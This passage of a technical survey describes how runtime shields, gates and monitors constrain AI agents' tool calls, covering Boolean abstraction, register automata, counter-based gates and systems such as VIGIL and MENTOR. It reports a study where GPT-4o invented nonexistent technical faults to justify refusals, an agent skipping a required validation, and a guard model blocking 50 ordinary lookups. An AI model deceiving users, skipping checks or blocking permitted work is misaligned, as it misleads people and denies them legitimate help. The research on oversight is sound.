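Argument classes sort the values that the agent sends, but some rules relate a sent value to one the agent has just received. Suppose the bank reports the company's balance before each payment. One rule forbids the office assistant to pay more than the balance, and another requires it to pay at least 10 in the step after a reminder. The class of payments that are "at least 10 and within the balance" has members when the balance is 50 but none when it is 7. If the finite game included the letter for this class at every balance, it would include a move that the assistant does not always have, as with the empty class of files under both /reports and /private.

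Andoni Rodríguez and César Sánchez of the IMDEA Software Institute in Madrid developed a method that, for a large family of rules, turns a game over infinitely many values into a finite game with the same winner. They also co-wrote most of the later work on the subject.

### Temporal logic over data

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes sequences of steps. Its formulas combine propositions, which are true or false at each step, using "and", "or", "not" and time operators such as "next" and "always". In LTL, rule A becomes "always, if the assistant reads a private file, then from the next step on it never emails an outsider".

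LTL modulo theories replaces the propositions with statements about data, such as x < 2. A theory specifies the data and the operations and comparisons the statements may use, for example whole numbers with addition and "less than". A single comparison or its negation is a literal. The environment sets some of the variables and the agent sets the others, and one literal may contain both kinds of variable.

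Rodríguez and Sánchez (2023), in *Boolean Abstractions for Realizability Modulo Theories (Extended version)*, use a small example. In each step the environment picks a whole number x, and the agent answers with a whole number y. Two conditions must hold at every step:

- If x < 2, then y > 1 in the next step.
- If x ≥ 2, then y < x in the same step.

### The Boolean abstraction

The method builds a finite game in four steps:

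1. Collect the literals. Three are enough here, x < 2, y > 1 and y < x, because x ≥ 2 is the negation of x < 2. A true-or-false variable replaces each of them.
2. For each of the eight combinations of truth values, find the values of x for which the agent has a y that produces exactly this combination.
3. Put two values of x into the same group if they leave the agent the same combinations.
4. Add a constraint to the rule: the environment names a group, and the agent must answer with a combination that is available in that group.

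The example has three groups:

| Environment's x | y > 1 and y < x | y > 1 and y ≥ x | y ≤ 1 and y < x | y ≤ 1 and y ≥ x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 2 | no | yes | yes | yes |
| equal to 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| above 2 | yes | yes | yes | no |

The number 2 gets its own group because no whole number lies between 1 and 2. The rule's only test is x < 2, and sorting x by that test alone would have put 2 in the same group as every larger number.

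The environment can now win in two steps. It first chooses "below 2", which forces the agent to choose a y above 1 in the next step. It then chooses "equal to 2", which requires that y to be below x as well, and the table entry for that combination is "no". The rule therefore has no controller and no shield. Without the constraint from step 4, the agent could claim "y > 1 and y < x" at every step, and the finite game would look winnable.

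Whether the agent can win depends on the theory. If x and y can be any real numbers, the agent wins by always answering 1.5. With whole numbers, it wins if the second condition is relaxed to y ≤ x, because it can then always answer 2.

Rodríguez and Sánchez prove that the original rule has a controller exactly when the finite version has one. Their proof matches moves between the two games. When the environment picks an x in the original game, the matching move in the finite game is the group containing x. When the agent picks a combination in the finite game, some y produces it in the original game, by step 2. All literals then have the same truth values in both games, and the rule depends only on those values. A safety rule also remains a safety rule, so existing tools for finite games can solve the finite version.

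For the same reason, the combinations form an exact alphabet. The incoming value and the action together determine the letter, so a payment of 20 can have one letter when the balance is 50 and another when it is 7.

### From truth values back to numbers

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, built shields on this abstraction. In their example, x < 10 requires y > 9 in the next step, and x ≥ 10 requires y ≤ x in the same step. A shield exists, since always answering 10 is safe. At each step, the shield works as follows:

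1. It finds the group that contains x.
2. It evaluates the literals on x and the agent's proposed y.
3. If the resulting combination keeps the game in its winning region, y passes unchanged.
4. If not, the shield picks a combination that does, and a solver finds a y that produces it for the actual x.

The solver is a program that finds values satisfying a formula of the theory. Its search always succeeds because the finite game allows only combinations that some y can produce. *From Realizability Modulo Theories to Synthesis Modulo Theories Part 1* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2023) had already used a solver in this way to turn a finite controller into one that outputs numbers.

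Suppose the inputs are 15, 15, 7, 5 and 10, and the agent answers 6, 5, 13, 16 and 11. The first four answers comply. At the fifth step, the earlier input of 5 requires y > 9 and the current input of 10 requires y ≤ 10, so the solver replaces 11 with 10, the only whole number that fits.

If several values are safe, the solver can return the one closest to the agent's proposal. When the agent proposes too large a payment, this would typically be the largest permitted amount. But a company may not want that correction, since paying 40 toward a bill of 60 can obey every rule and still leave the bill partly unpaid. For a language agent, the solver's value may be more useful in the error message, as an example of what the shield would accept.

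A version of the shield that needs fewer resources uses a single winning strategy instead of the whole winning region. The strategy selects one combination per step, and the shield replaces every answer that produces a different one, even if that answer is safe.

Rodríguez and colleagues compared their shields with an earlier method for numerical shields on the earlier method's 13 specifications. The part of their shields that works with truth values took less than half as long on average as the earlier method's counterpart, even though it included corrections and the counterpart only detected violations. Their shields produced a concrete value in 0.157 milliseconds on average, or 0.171 when the solver had to return the closest safe value, compared with 0.557 for the earlier method. The comparison covers only speed, not how often either shield interfered with safe behavior.

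### What the abstraction costs

The expensive part comes before the agent runs. With n literals there are 2^n combinations, and any set of combinations could turn out to be what some group of inputs leaves to the agent. The method therefore has 2^(2^n) candidates to consider. Rodríguez and Sánchez measured the time on synthetic specifications with two variables:

| Literals | Candidates | Checking each candidate | Faster search |
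|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 256 | 3.4 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| 4 | 65,536 | 47 minutes | 17 seconds |
| 5 | about 4.3 billion | no result | 69 seconds |
| 6 | about 1.8 × 10^19 | no result | 6.7 minutes |
| 7 | about 3.4 × 10^38 | no result | about 1 hour |

When the faster search finds a small contradiction in one candidate, it discards every other candidate with the same contradiction. Literals that share no variables can also go into separate, smaller problems. The largest problem solved, from a specification for a train, had 12 literals and took almost two hours. Solving the finite games afterward took less than seven seconds in every case.

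Using fewer variables can save time. *Predictable and Performant Reactive Synthesis Modulo Theories via Functional Synthesis* (2024) points out that one Boolean variable can replace a larger part of the rule if that part contains no temporal operator.

The faster search also skips groups that an opponent playing to win would never choose, which is a less obvious drawback. In the first example, an x above 2 leaves the agent all the combinations that x = 2 does and one more, so an environment playing to win would choose 2. Dropping the group "above 2" therefore does not change who wins, but a real environment is not playing to win and will send values above 2.

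*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* gives an example in which x = 9 leaves the agent fewer combinations than any smaller x, so the search can drop the group "below 9". The shield then treats x = 0 as if it were 9. If the agent answers y = 2, which is safe, the shield replaces it with a number such as −1, because no y can be both at most 9 and above x when x is 9. The shield is still sound, but it is no longer as lenient as possible. To lose nothing, the designer has to keep every group and use the whole winning region, which is the option that takes the most computation.

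### When no shield exists

Synthesis can also fail because the rules conflict, and the answer "no shield exists" does little to help the designer fix them. Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025), in *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, look for a short sequence of environment moves that forces a violation. They write out the rule for k steps, use a solver to check whether such a sequence exists, and increase k until the solver finds one.

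An unconditional explanation is a fixed list of moves that works whatever the agent does. For the first example, the list is x = 1, then x = 2. For the office assistant with one letter per tool, all three office rules and the service rule, the single move of a customer asking a question would be enough.

In a conditional explanation, the environment reacts to the agent. In one example, the environment opens with x = 7. If the agent answers with a negative number, the agent's next y must be above 9, and the environment plays 10, which requires y to be below 10. If the agent answers with zero or more, its next y must be at most 9, and the environment plays 18, which requires y to be above 18. This explanation takes two steps, while the shortest fixed list for the same rule takes four. A designer may still find the longer list easier to understand.

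Rodríguez and colleagues tested the search on eight industrial specifications in two versions each. Once the Boolean abstraction was available, searching for fixed lists of up to 100 moves took 8 to 14 seconds, compared with 11 to 19 seconds for a solver working directly on the numbers. Conditional explanations were much harder to find. With the abstraction, 10-step searches took between six minutes and an hour and a half, and only half of the 20-step searches gave a result. Without it, a third of the searches failed even at 10 steps.

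Conflicting rules can also affect what a language agent tells its users. Rodríguez, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Is Your Agent Playing Dead?*, gave GPT-4o, an older model, the role of a bank employee whose finite-state rules blocked the customer's request. The prompts then ruled out honest replies one by one, for example by forbidding the model to step out of its role. The model invented no technical faults in 360 turns while honest replies were still allowed. When most or all of them were ruled out, it invented faults in six of eight long sessions, in one case blaming a slow "hand-off" between two computer systems that did not exist. The conditions were extreme, but the results suggest that a shield should leave the model an honest reply when it refuses an action. The study also proposes checking, before the model replies, that all active constraints can hold together. Synthesis does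 this in advance, but only for constraints written as formulas.

### A robot that takes spoken-style commands

*SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) describes the closest application to a language agent, a simulated four-legged robot. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translates commands such as "Trot slowly and turn left" into a 17-bit word with fields for gait, speed, turning and posture. A second, 20-bit word describes the terrain, slope, obstacles, wind and battery. One rule limits the speed level to 3 on slippery ground, and another limits it to 5 in the step after any level above 10.

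The experiment covered four robot models, with 120 runs of 1,000 steps each. Without a shield, the robots broke the rules 495 times under human commands and 560 times when a language model planned the route. With the shield, they never did. The proof predicts this result because the same rules defined the violations. The experiment therefore mainly tested whether the software works and is fast enough. The shield needed about 0.1 milliseconds per step.

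The shield also lowered the robots' average speed level from about 11 to 7 in runs with vague or playful commands. In longer runs, explaining each correction to the planning model reduced its repeated unsafe proposals by 59 percent.

A 17-bit word has only 131,072 values, so the robot's action set is already finite. The translator maps every command to one of these values, including "Let's dance like a kangaroo." An email or a shell command has no comparable fixed format. There seems to be no published test of Boolean abstraction on an agent that makes open-ended tool calls. Shields for such agents have used other methods, such as the separate argument checks of Anand and colleagues.

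### Which rules fit

The first requirement is that the theory have an algorithm that can answer every question of the form "are there values such that, for all other values, this holds?" The method needs this because it decides whether a group has any members by asking whether there is an x for which certain combinations are possible and all others are impossible. Such algorithms exist for whole numbers with addition and comparison, for real numbers even with multiplication, and for fixed-length machine words, but not for whole numbers with unrestricted multiplication. For strings, testing for equality or a fixed prefix causes no difficulty, but unrestricted concatenation does.

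Rule A fits because each of its literals tests one path or one address. But the assistant chooses both the path and the address, and no incoming value limits its choice, so the abstraction only reproduces the letters a designer would have written by hand. It becomes useful when the company adds rules like the one about the bank balance.

Rule C does not fit, because no such theory defines "contains personal data". A designer can replace that condition with a true-or-false variable that a labeler sets, but the guarantee then covers only the labels. The solver also cannot help with corrections, because it cannot turn the answer "an email without personal data" into an actual email.

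Rule B fails for a different reason. A literal can compare only values from the same step, but rule B adds up amounts from different steps and checks whether the recipients match. Rodríguez and Sánchez exclude such comparisons to keep the problem solvable. Temporal Stream Logic, a related language that can carry values from step to step, is undecidable even for safety rules. Fixed-length words are an exception, because a finite state can store them. *SafeTap*, for instance, assumes that the slope changes by at most 2 between steps.

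For rule B, the application can partly avoid this by keeping the totals itself and supplying the recipient's current total as an incoming number x, so that the rule becomes x + y ≤ 100 within a single step. The shield then enforces rule B exactly but, as with any total kept outside the game, it cannot plan ahead. Suppose that only one invoice, for at most 100, arrives in a session, and the assistant must pay it at once. The assistant can comply by making no other payments. In the game, however, the environment may report that the sender has already received 100, so synthesis finds no shield.

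## Automata that remember data values

Rule B requires comparing the recipient of each transfer with the recipients of earlier ones, which neither argument classes nor the Boolean abstraction can do. Some automata with finitely many states can do this because they also store some of the values they read and compare later values with them.

### Data words, guards and registers

A data word is a sequence of pairs, each with a label from a finite set and a value from an infinite one. An agent's run is a data word whose labels are tool names and whose values are arguments. Suppose the office assistant gets two more tools, authenticate(user) and read_record(user), and a rule that it may read a user's record only after authenticating that same user. The run authenticate(ann), read_record(ann), read_record(bob) breaks the rule at its last step.

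A finite automaton over tool names can record that the assistant has authenticated somebody, but not whom. Symbolic automata are more expressive. *A Theory of Hanoi Omega-Automata and Games* (2026) defines them with formulas of a decidable theory on their transitions, so a single transition can cover infinitely many values, such as every path under /private. Games on these automata are decidable if an algorithm can translate them into ordinary finite games, but they can still be hard to solve. Even when the formulas contain only Boolean variables, one step of a safety game can encode the problem of deciding whether every choice by the environment has a suitable answer, which is believed to be harder than ordinary satisfiability.

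Symbolic automata cannot express the authentication rule, because each formula tests only the current value. An automaton has finitely many formulas and there are infinitely many user names, so there are two users u and v whose names satisfy exactly the same formulas. Authenticating u then leads to the same state as authenticating v. The automaton therefore cannot distinguish reading u's record after authenticate(u), which is compliant, from reading it after authenticate(v), which is a violation.

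Michael Kaminski and Nissim Francez introduced register automata in 1994 to make such comparisons possible. A register automaton has a fixed number of memory cells, called registers. In the version that Exibard, Filiot and Reynier (2019), in *Synthesis of Data Word Transducers*, use, each step has three parts:

1. The automaton compares the incoming value with the values in its registers.
2. It stores the incoming value in some of the registers, or in none.
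3. It moves to a new state that depends on the label and the result of the comparisons.

For the authentication rule, one register could hold the user whom the assistant authenticated last. Another option is to run a separate two-state monitor for every user:

| Call | Does it comply? | One register | One monitor per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| authenticate(ann) | yes | stores ann | marks ann as authenticated |
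| authenticate(bob) | yes | replaces ann with bob | marks bob as authenticated |
| read_record(ann) | yes | blocks | permits |
| read_record(carol) | no | blocks | blocks |

The single register is sound but too strict, because it overwrites ann when bob logs in. It would be exact if the company wanted each login to end the previous one. With k registers, the same problem occurs once k + 1 different users have logged in. At least one of them is not in any register, and the automaton cannot distinguish that user from somebody who never logged in, since both differ from every stored value.

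Using one monitor per user avoids this limit. Each monitor is finite and receives only the calls that name its user, and the application creates a new monitor whenever a new name appears. Memory use therefore grows with the number of users.

### Synthesis over infinite alphabets

Checking a run against a deterministic register automaton takes only a few comparisons per call. Synthesis is much harder because it requires deciding whether some controller can follow the rule whatever values the environment sends.

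The usual approach is to discard the values and play a finite game over comparisons. Each letter records how the incoming value compares with the registers and which registers store it. This makes the alphabet finite again, but some sequences of letters match no actual sequence of values. *Church Synthesis on Register Automata over Linearly Ordered Data Domains* (Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov, 2020) gives an example in which the environment names an upper bound and must then keep choosing larger numbers below it. Each step looks possible given the one before. With fractions the environment can continue forever, but with whole numbers it eventually runs out. A finite game that ignored this would allow the environment impossible moves, so synthesis might fail even when a controller exists.

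Whether an algorithm can solve the problem depends on the comparisons and on how the automaton expresses the rule. A deterministic automaton has one run on each data word. A nondeterministic automaton can have several and accepts if at least one succeeds, while a universal automaton accepts only if all of them do. Universal automata suit rules about many users. For example, a universal automaton needs only one register for the rule that the assistant never emails a user who has withdrawn consent. At every withdrawal, it starts another run, which stores that user and fails if it later reads an email to the same user. *Bounded Synthesis of Register Transducers* (2018) has a similar one-register automaton for the rule that a grant with the same value must follow every request.

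The main results are as follows:

| Comparisons | Automaton for the rule | Controller | Can an algorithm decide whether one exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| equality | deterministic | outputs only stored values | yes, in exponential time |
| equality | universal | any number of registers | no |
| equality | universal | at most k registers | yes, in doubly exponential time |
| equality | nondeterministic | any number of registers, or at most k | no |
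| order on whole numbers | deterministic | outputs any number | no |
| order on whole numbers | deterministic | answers from a finite list | yes, in exponential time |
| order on whole numbers | universal | at most k registers | yes, in doubly exponential time |

In the first row, the controller never needs more registers than the rule's automaton. The entry for universal automata is "no" because that number is hard to bound. In their proof, Exibard and colleagues let the environment send a list of any length and require the controller to repeat every value on it forever, which no controller with a fixed number of registers can do for every list. The controller may instead output a word that some other universal automaton A accepts. If A accepts a word with k different values, k + 2 registers are enough, because the controller can repeat short lists and answer long ones with A's word, rewritten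 using values from the list. If A accepts nothing, no controller exists. A synthesis algorithm would therefore determine whether A accepts anything, and no algorithm can do that for all universal register automata.

When automata can compare whole numbers by order, synthesis is undecidable even if the automata are deterministic, because the two players can simulate a program with two counters. A player can check that one number is exactly one more than another by challenging the opponent to name a number in between. The simulation fails if the controller can only choose from a finite list, which is why that version is decidable.

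A gate that answers each proposed call with "allow" or "block" fits this version, with the language model treated as part of the environment. But this gate cannot satisfy a rule that requires an action, since the model might never propose it. The gate would also need ready-made actions to output, such as a standard reply to the customer whose address is in a register. The 2020 results cover this case because they extend to controllers that output only stored values.

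*A Generic Solution to Register-bounded Synthesis with an Application to Discrete Orders* (Exibard, Filiot and Khalimov, 2022) proved the result in the table's last row and extended it to strings with a test for whether one is a prefix of another. This test suits file paths, once the labeler has normalized them so that a folder's path is a prefix of the paths inside it.

Limiting the rule's automaton to a single register does not make synthesis decidable in general. In *One-clock synthesis problems*, Lasota, Lehaut and colleagues (2026) studied games in which a nondeterministic automaton with one clock defines who wins. They considered eight versions, all undecidable, which differ in whose winning condition the automaton defines, which player needs a strategy, and whether that strategy must have finite memory. They state that the same holds with one register instead of a clock, but leave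 those proofs to a longer version.

### What a gate can enforce

Register automata can compare values but cannot add them, so rule B needs counters as well. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) studies automata with both, for an assistant that sends emails and transfers money. These automata have finitely many states, a fixed number of registers and a separate set of counters for each key, such as each recipient. A counter starts at zero when its key first appears.

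A gate in this theory decides about each call before the call takes effect, based on the effects so far. It enforces a rule effectively if it never lets a violation through and never changes a compliant run. Ray proves that a gate built from a given class of automata can effectively enforce a rule exactly when two conditions hold. The rule must be a safety property, and an automaton of that class must recognize the finite runs that can still continue without a violation. (The theorem leaves out rules that no run satisfies.)

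One direction of the proof is simple, because the gate can run the automaton and block every call that would lead to a bad state. The rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment, which is not a safety property, illustrates the other direction. The gate has to allow the payment, because a compliant run can begin with it. If no confirmation ever comes, the gate has allowed a violation it cannot undo. A mechanism that could hold the payment back until the confirmation arrived would enforce the rule, but a gate has to decide at once. Letting the gate replace calls as well as block them does not enlarge the set of enforceable rules.

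The theorem assumes that any outside question in the rule, such as whether an email contains personal data, is answered correctly. Ray treats fallible judges separately. The theorem also assumes that a blocked call has no effect and that doing nothing is always safe. Doing nothing is not always safe under the service rule, so a gate that only blocks bad calls does not replace the game there.

### Can the rules ever be violated?

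Before deploying a set of rules, a company may want to know whether any run could violate it. If none could, the rules block nothing, which usually means someone made a mistake writing them. Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for all automata with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Such an automaton can simulate any program for a two-counter machine, carrying out one instruction per call. If the program's halting state is the bad state, a violation is possible exactly when the program halts. Enforcing the rules is still easy because the gate only has to carry out the next instruction.

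Ray also identifies a restricted class for which the question is decidable in polynomial space, meaning that the memory needed grows only polynomially with the length of the rules. Its main restrictions are:

- Counters never go down.
- A test compares one counter, or one counter plus the amount in the current call, with a constant and never with another counter.
- A call names one key, and the monitor for that key reads and changes nothing that belongs to other keys.

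The class also allows a fixed number of counters outside the keys, such as one for a company-wide budget, and separate monitors with registers for rules such as authentication. It does not allow these parts to test one another's contents.

The ban on comparing counters is necessary because the difference between two growing counters can decrease. The earlier rule that outside emails must never outnumber approvals requires such a comparison, so it is outside the class.

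### Exact enforcement of rule B

Rule B fits, with the recipient as the key and one counter for the total that each recipient has received. The gate blocks transfer(r, v) if r's total plus v exceeds 100, and otherwise adds v to the total:

| Call | Recipient's total before | Total if allowed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| transfer("bob", 60) | 0 | 60 | allow |
| transfer("carol", 60) | 0 | 60 | allow |
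| transfer("bob", 41) | 60 | 101 | block |
| transfer("bob", 40) | 60 | 100 | allow |
| transfer("carol", 40) | 60 | 100 | allow |

The shield with one shared counter blocked the transfer to Carol, but this gate blocks only the call that would break the rule. The blocked call leaves Bob's total at 60, so a small enough transfer to him still goes through. Each decision requires looking up one recipient, which takes time logarithmic in the number of recipients so far. The gate still depends on a labeler to identify correctly whether "bob" and "robert" are the same account.

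A daily cap works the same way if a trusted clock attaches the date to each call and the key combines the recipient and the date. No counter has to go down at midnight, because each recipient has a new key each day.

Any programmer could write this gate. Ray's contribution is showing that an algorithm can also analyze the rule in advance, even though there are infinitely many possible recipients and amounts. The analysis makes the problem finite in two ways.

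All totals above 100 behave alike, because Rule B never compares a total with anything above 100 and totals never fall. The analysis therefore first replaces each total n with min(n, 101), which leaves 102 values, and caps amounts similarly.

It then reduces all the recipients to one. Suppose a run violates rule B, and let r be the first recipient to exceed the cap. If we delete every transfer to anyone else, r's totals stay the same, so the shorter run still violates the rule. Conversely, a violating run with a single recipient is also a violating run of the full system. So a violation is possible exactly when it is possible with one recipient, and the search needs 102 values instead of 102^10 combinations for ten recipients. It quickly finds a violation, for example transfer(r, 60) followed by transfer(r, 41).

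The search result is more useful when limits interact. Suppose the payment system accepts at most nine transfers to any recipient, each of at most 10. With these limits built into the monitor, the search would show that no recipient's total can exceed 90, so a cap of 100 on that total has no effect.

One recipient would no longer be enough if the company added a rule that Bob must never receive more than Carol. Deleting Carol's transfers could then turn a compliant run into a violation.

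### VIGIL

A checker can store the whole run instead of only values selected in advance. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that use skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, scripts and tools. A skill's documentation often contains rules, such as "validate the file before you use it".

When the agent proposes a call, VIGIL takes four steps:

1. It converts the calls so far, and the proposed one, into typed events. Each event has an action, named arguments, a success or failure mark and a shortened output.
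2. A language model translates the written rules into a small formal language, using only actions, argument names and values from the run. Ordinary code rejects statements that do not fit this vocabulary.
3. A solver checks each statement against the events.
4. If a statement fails, VIGIL blocks the call and reports which event caused the failure.

A variable can connect values in different events. The authentication rule becomes "a successful authenticate with user = x must come before every read_record with user = x". For each read_record event e, the solver then requires an earlier authenticate event e′ with

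e′[user] = e[user].

This works for any number of users, since VIGIL keeps every event. But the language has no operator for adding amounts, so it cannot express rule B.

In one recorded run, an agent processed dashcam video. One tool estimated the camera's motion, and another used that estimate to find moving objects. The rules required the agent to validate the estimate before using it, but the agent validated only the final output. That check passed, and every call had the right format. VIGIL detected the violation because the run contained no earlier validation of that particular estimate.

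The method assumes that the record is complete. If the record contains no authentication for ann, VIGIL proceeds as if none took place. A missing authentication event would therefore cause a false alarm, and a missing read_record event could hide a violation.

Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, 72 of which violated a rule. They compared it with AgentSpec and Progent, which check calls as the agent proposes them, and with Claude Opus 4.6 judging the whole run:

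| System | Violations found, of 72 | False alarms, of 80 compliant runs |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | 48 | 5 |
| Progent | 40 | 47 |
| AgentSpec | 34 | 12 |

VIGIL found 95.8 percent of violations (its recall), and 89.6 percent of its alarms were correct (its precision). Without the step that extracts arguments from commands and scripts, recall fell to 63.9 percent, so tool names and event order alone were not enough. On AgentDojo, where a single call usually reveals the violation, VIGIL scored about the same as the model acting as judge.

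The recall figure is probably optimistic for ordinary use, because the researchers counted a run as a violation only if they could identify the responsible events in its record. VIGIL missed violations when the record was incomplete. In one run, a script created an unencrypted archive and deleted the original file without the required check in between, but the record contained only the call that started the script. False alarms came from errors in translating the rules. For example, the language model dropped the word "bulk" from a rule about bulk calendar changes, so VIGIL flagged a change to a single event.

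Checking a run took 0.27 seconds on average, and translating the rules took about four seconds. A company could translate each skill's rules once, have a person review the result, and then reuse it.

### Checking without looking ahead

VIGIL checks only the events so far and the proposed call. If a rule requires something to happen later, such as a reply to every customer, VIGIL checks it only after the run ends, which is too late to prevent a violation.

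Anticipatory monitoring also considers how the run could continue. Winkler, Klassen and colleagues (2026), in *Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces*, distinguish four verdicts, based on whether the run currently satisfies or violates a rule and whether that can still change. Suppose a whole number x must increase at every step and equal 2 at some point. After the values 0 and 1, the run does not yet satisfy the rule but still can. After 0 and 3, it never will, and an anticipatory monitor reports this immediately.

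When rules involve arithmetic across steps, no algorithm can always find the right verdict. The usual method builds an automaton in advance, but with arithmetic this construction often never finishes. Winkler and colleagues instead rewrite the rule after each event into what remains to be satisfied, and use a solver to check whether that is still possible. For rules without arithmetic, their method solved 18 percent more test problems than the automaton method, but took about twice as long on problems that both could solve. For rules with arithmetic, it was faster and solved more problems.

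Even this lookahead is weaker than a shield's, because it checks only whether some continuation complies. Suppose rule A and the service rule are both in force and no customer is waiting. An anticipatory monitor would allow the private read that a synthesized shield forbids, since the run still complies if no customer ever writes.

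## Planning over tool names and checking arguments separately

Looking ahead can matter even when no arguments are involved. Suppose a company's manual requires the agent to archive a security scan before it ends a task, and forbids archiving once the ticket is closed. Closing the ticket first breaks neither rule, but the agent can then never finish the task properly. A checker that compares each call with each rule separately allows the agent to close the ticket first, while a finite game over tool names marks closing as unsafe until the agent has archived the scan.

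Because arguments make the game infinite, one can try leaving them out of it. The game then covers only the order of tool calls, and a separate check covers the arguments of each call as it arrives.

Such a system should also help the agent fulfill its duties. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) found that when a gate only refused calls, the remaining failures were omissions. Omissions are also common without a gate. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on tasks governed by written procedures. In 76 percent of the 10,895 failed checks, the agent had never made a call that the check required.

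### From a manual to a game

MENTOR, the system by Anand and colleagues that checked travel bookings in earlier examples, divides the work this way. Its inputs are the tool schemas and a manual written for people. In the travel example, the manual supplies the rules on distance checks, short routes and business class, and the user's request adds the duty to book the trip.

Three language-model agents translate the manual into formulas. A translator writes the formulas, and an evaluator invents sample runs and marks each one as compliant or not. Ordinary code then compares the marks with what the formulas imply. If they disagree, the translator revises the formulas or disputes the mark, and an orchestrator settles any remaining disagreements. The loop stops when the formulas agree with all the marks or after a fixed number of rounds. Agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the formulas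 match the manual.

Temporal formulas cover the order of calls. For a trip from x to y, the distance rule is

¬(book_train(x, y) ∨ book_flight(x, y)) W check_distance(x, y).

The operator W ("weak until") forbids both bookings until a distance check takes place, and forever if none does. Argument constraints restrict the values passed to the tools. For example, one allows business class only if the run has established that there is an urgent reason and that no economy seats are available.

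Every run ends with a special call, `done`, so duties can be restated as safety properties, which a shield can enforce. For example, the duty "the agent eventually books the trip", which is not a safety property, becomes "the agent never calls `done` before a confirmed booking", which is.

MENTOR compiles the temporal formulas into a finite game. Each position records what the rest of the run still has to satisfy. A template then marks some tools at each position as unsafe, because they break a rule immediately or make a later violation unavoidable, and others as progressing, because they help to fulfill an open duty:

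| Position | Unsafe | Progressing |
|---|---|---|
| distance not yet checked | book_train, book_flight, done | check_distance |
| route under 500 km | book_flight, done | book_train |
| route of 500 km or more | done | book_train, book_flight |
| longer route, booking confirmed | none | done |

The agent may use any safe tool. For example, it could check the distance again, although this would bring it no closer to a booking.

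The templates come from work on robots. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) computes them for two kinds of environment. In the strict kind, the agent must succeed whatever the environment does, while in the milder kind, results are random and the agent must succeed with probability 1. The travel example cannot meet the strict standard, because an airline that rejected every booking would make success impossible.

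MENTOR's standard may be weaker than both. Anand and colleagues describe a call as safe if a compliant complete run still exists after it. Taken literally, this is only the test an anticipatory monitor applies.

### Advice and masked tokens

At runtime, a language model first translates the user's request and any free-text results into labels that the rules can use. When the agent proposes a call, MENTOR looks up the tool in the template and checks the arguments against the constraints:

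- If the tool is unsafe, MENTOR blocks the call, cites the rule and suggests a call that has to come first.
- If only the arguments are wrong, it blocks the call and uses a solver to find permitted values. For a forbidden business-class booking, it suggests the same flight in economy.
- If the call is allowed but fulfills no duty, it runs, and the agent receives a reminder of its open duties along with the result.

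This version, called the prompt shield, works with any model but depends on the model following the advice. The token shield intervenes while the model is writing. It needs access to the probabilities of the next token, and it changes the probability p of each token as follows before rescaling the total to 1:

- Tokens that can lead only to unsafe tool names get probability 0.
- Tokens that continue a progressing call get p + ηb.
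- All other tokens keep p.

In the experiments, η was 0.5. The counter b starts at 1 and increases with each step in which the agent does not make the progressing call. MENTOR masks the shared prefix of book_train and book_flight only when both are unsafe. It masks values one argument at a time, but two values may be forbidden only in combination, so it also checks the finished call again.

### What the experiments found

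The main tests used four domains from the MANTRA benchmark and two from SOPBench, which Anand and colleagues call AgentOrca. MANTRA's checks examine the calls and their arguments, not just the final outcome. Its Operations domain has a synthetic manual of 566 words and 20 tools, and Sneaky Sasquatch is based on the medical procedures in a video game. The measure is strict, because a task counts as solved only if the agent succeeds in all five runs. These are some of the results for the prompt shield:

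| Agent | Domain | No shield | MENTOR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 | Operations | 51% | 72% |
| Gemma 4 | Sneaky Sasquatch | 23% | 65% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | Operations | 62% | 77% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | airline | 34% | 61% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | retail | 23% | 26% |
| Llama 3.1 | bank (SOPBench) | 0% | 76% |
| Qwen3.6 | healthcare (SOPBench) | 87% | 92% |

The same research group built MENTOR and MANTRA, so the gains on SOPBench, which other researchers built, are useful confirmation.

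For Gemma 4 on Operations, AgentSpec reached 62 percent, Progent 47 percent, and DynaGuard, a language model trained to judge compliance, 28 percent. These systems often left the agent stuck. In one travel task, AgentSpec blocked a forbidden business-class booking in 13 of 20 runs but suggested no alternative. In 5 runs, the agent never booked a flight. In an airline task, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row, including simple lookups, because it wrongly classified each one as needing the user's confirmation.

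These failures suggest that much of MENTOR's advantage comes from its advice. *PolicyGuide* (2026), which leads agents through workflow graphs compiled from written policies, also reports a large gain, an average increase of 20 percentage points in the share of tasks solved in all four attempts. The MENTOR study varied the model that wrote the rules, the method of writing them and the labeler, but never removed the game while keeping the advice. It is therefore unknown how much of MENTOR's gain comes from looking ahead.

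The agent's success depended heavily on the quality of the rules. When the open model Qwen3.8 wrote them instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of Operations tasks that a Qwen3 agent solved in all three runs fell from 64 to 34 percent.

The prompt shield helped Llama 3.1 in three of the four MANTRA domains. On the airline tasks, the share it solved in all five runs rose from 20 percent to between 36 and 41 percent, depending on the labeler. The prompt shield did not help on Sneaky Sasquatch. In one task, the agent had to check the inventory before giving food to a patient with low magnesium. When it tried to give the patient milk, MENTOR blocked the call and named the call it had to make first, but the agent tried to give milk again and never checked the inventory. With the token shield, it could not write the forbidden call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.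 In that domain, Llama 3.1 solved 42 percent of tasks in all five runs with the token shield and at most 14 percent with the prompt shield. On Operations, Gemma 4 did better with the prompt shield, where it scored 72 percent, than with the token shield, where it scored 57 percent.

MENTOR sometimes made an agent more consistent without making it more capable. On Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solved in all five runs rose from 49 to 63 percent, while the share it solved at least once fell from 95 to 86 percent.

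### A dead end caused by amounts

Because the template ranges only over tools, it can miss a dead end that depends on arguments. Suppose an assistant has a budget of 100. It must buy a license for 80 before it calls done, and it may buy an accessory for 30. Neither purchase is refundable.

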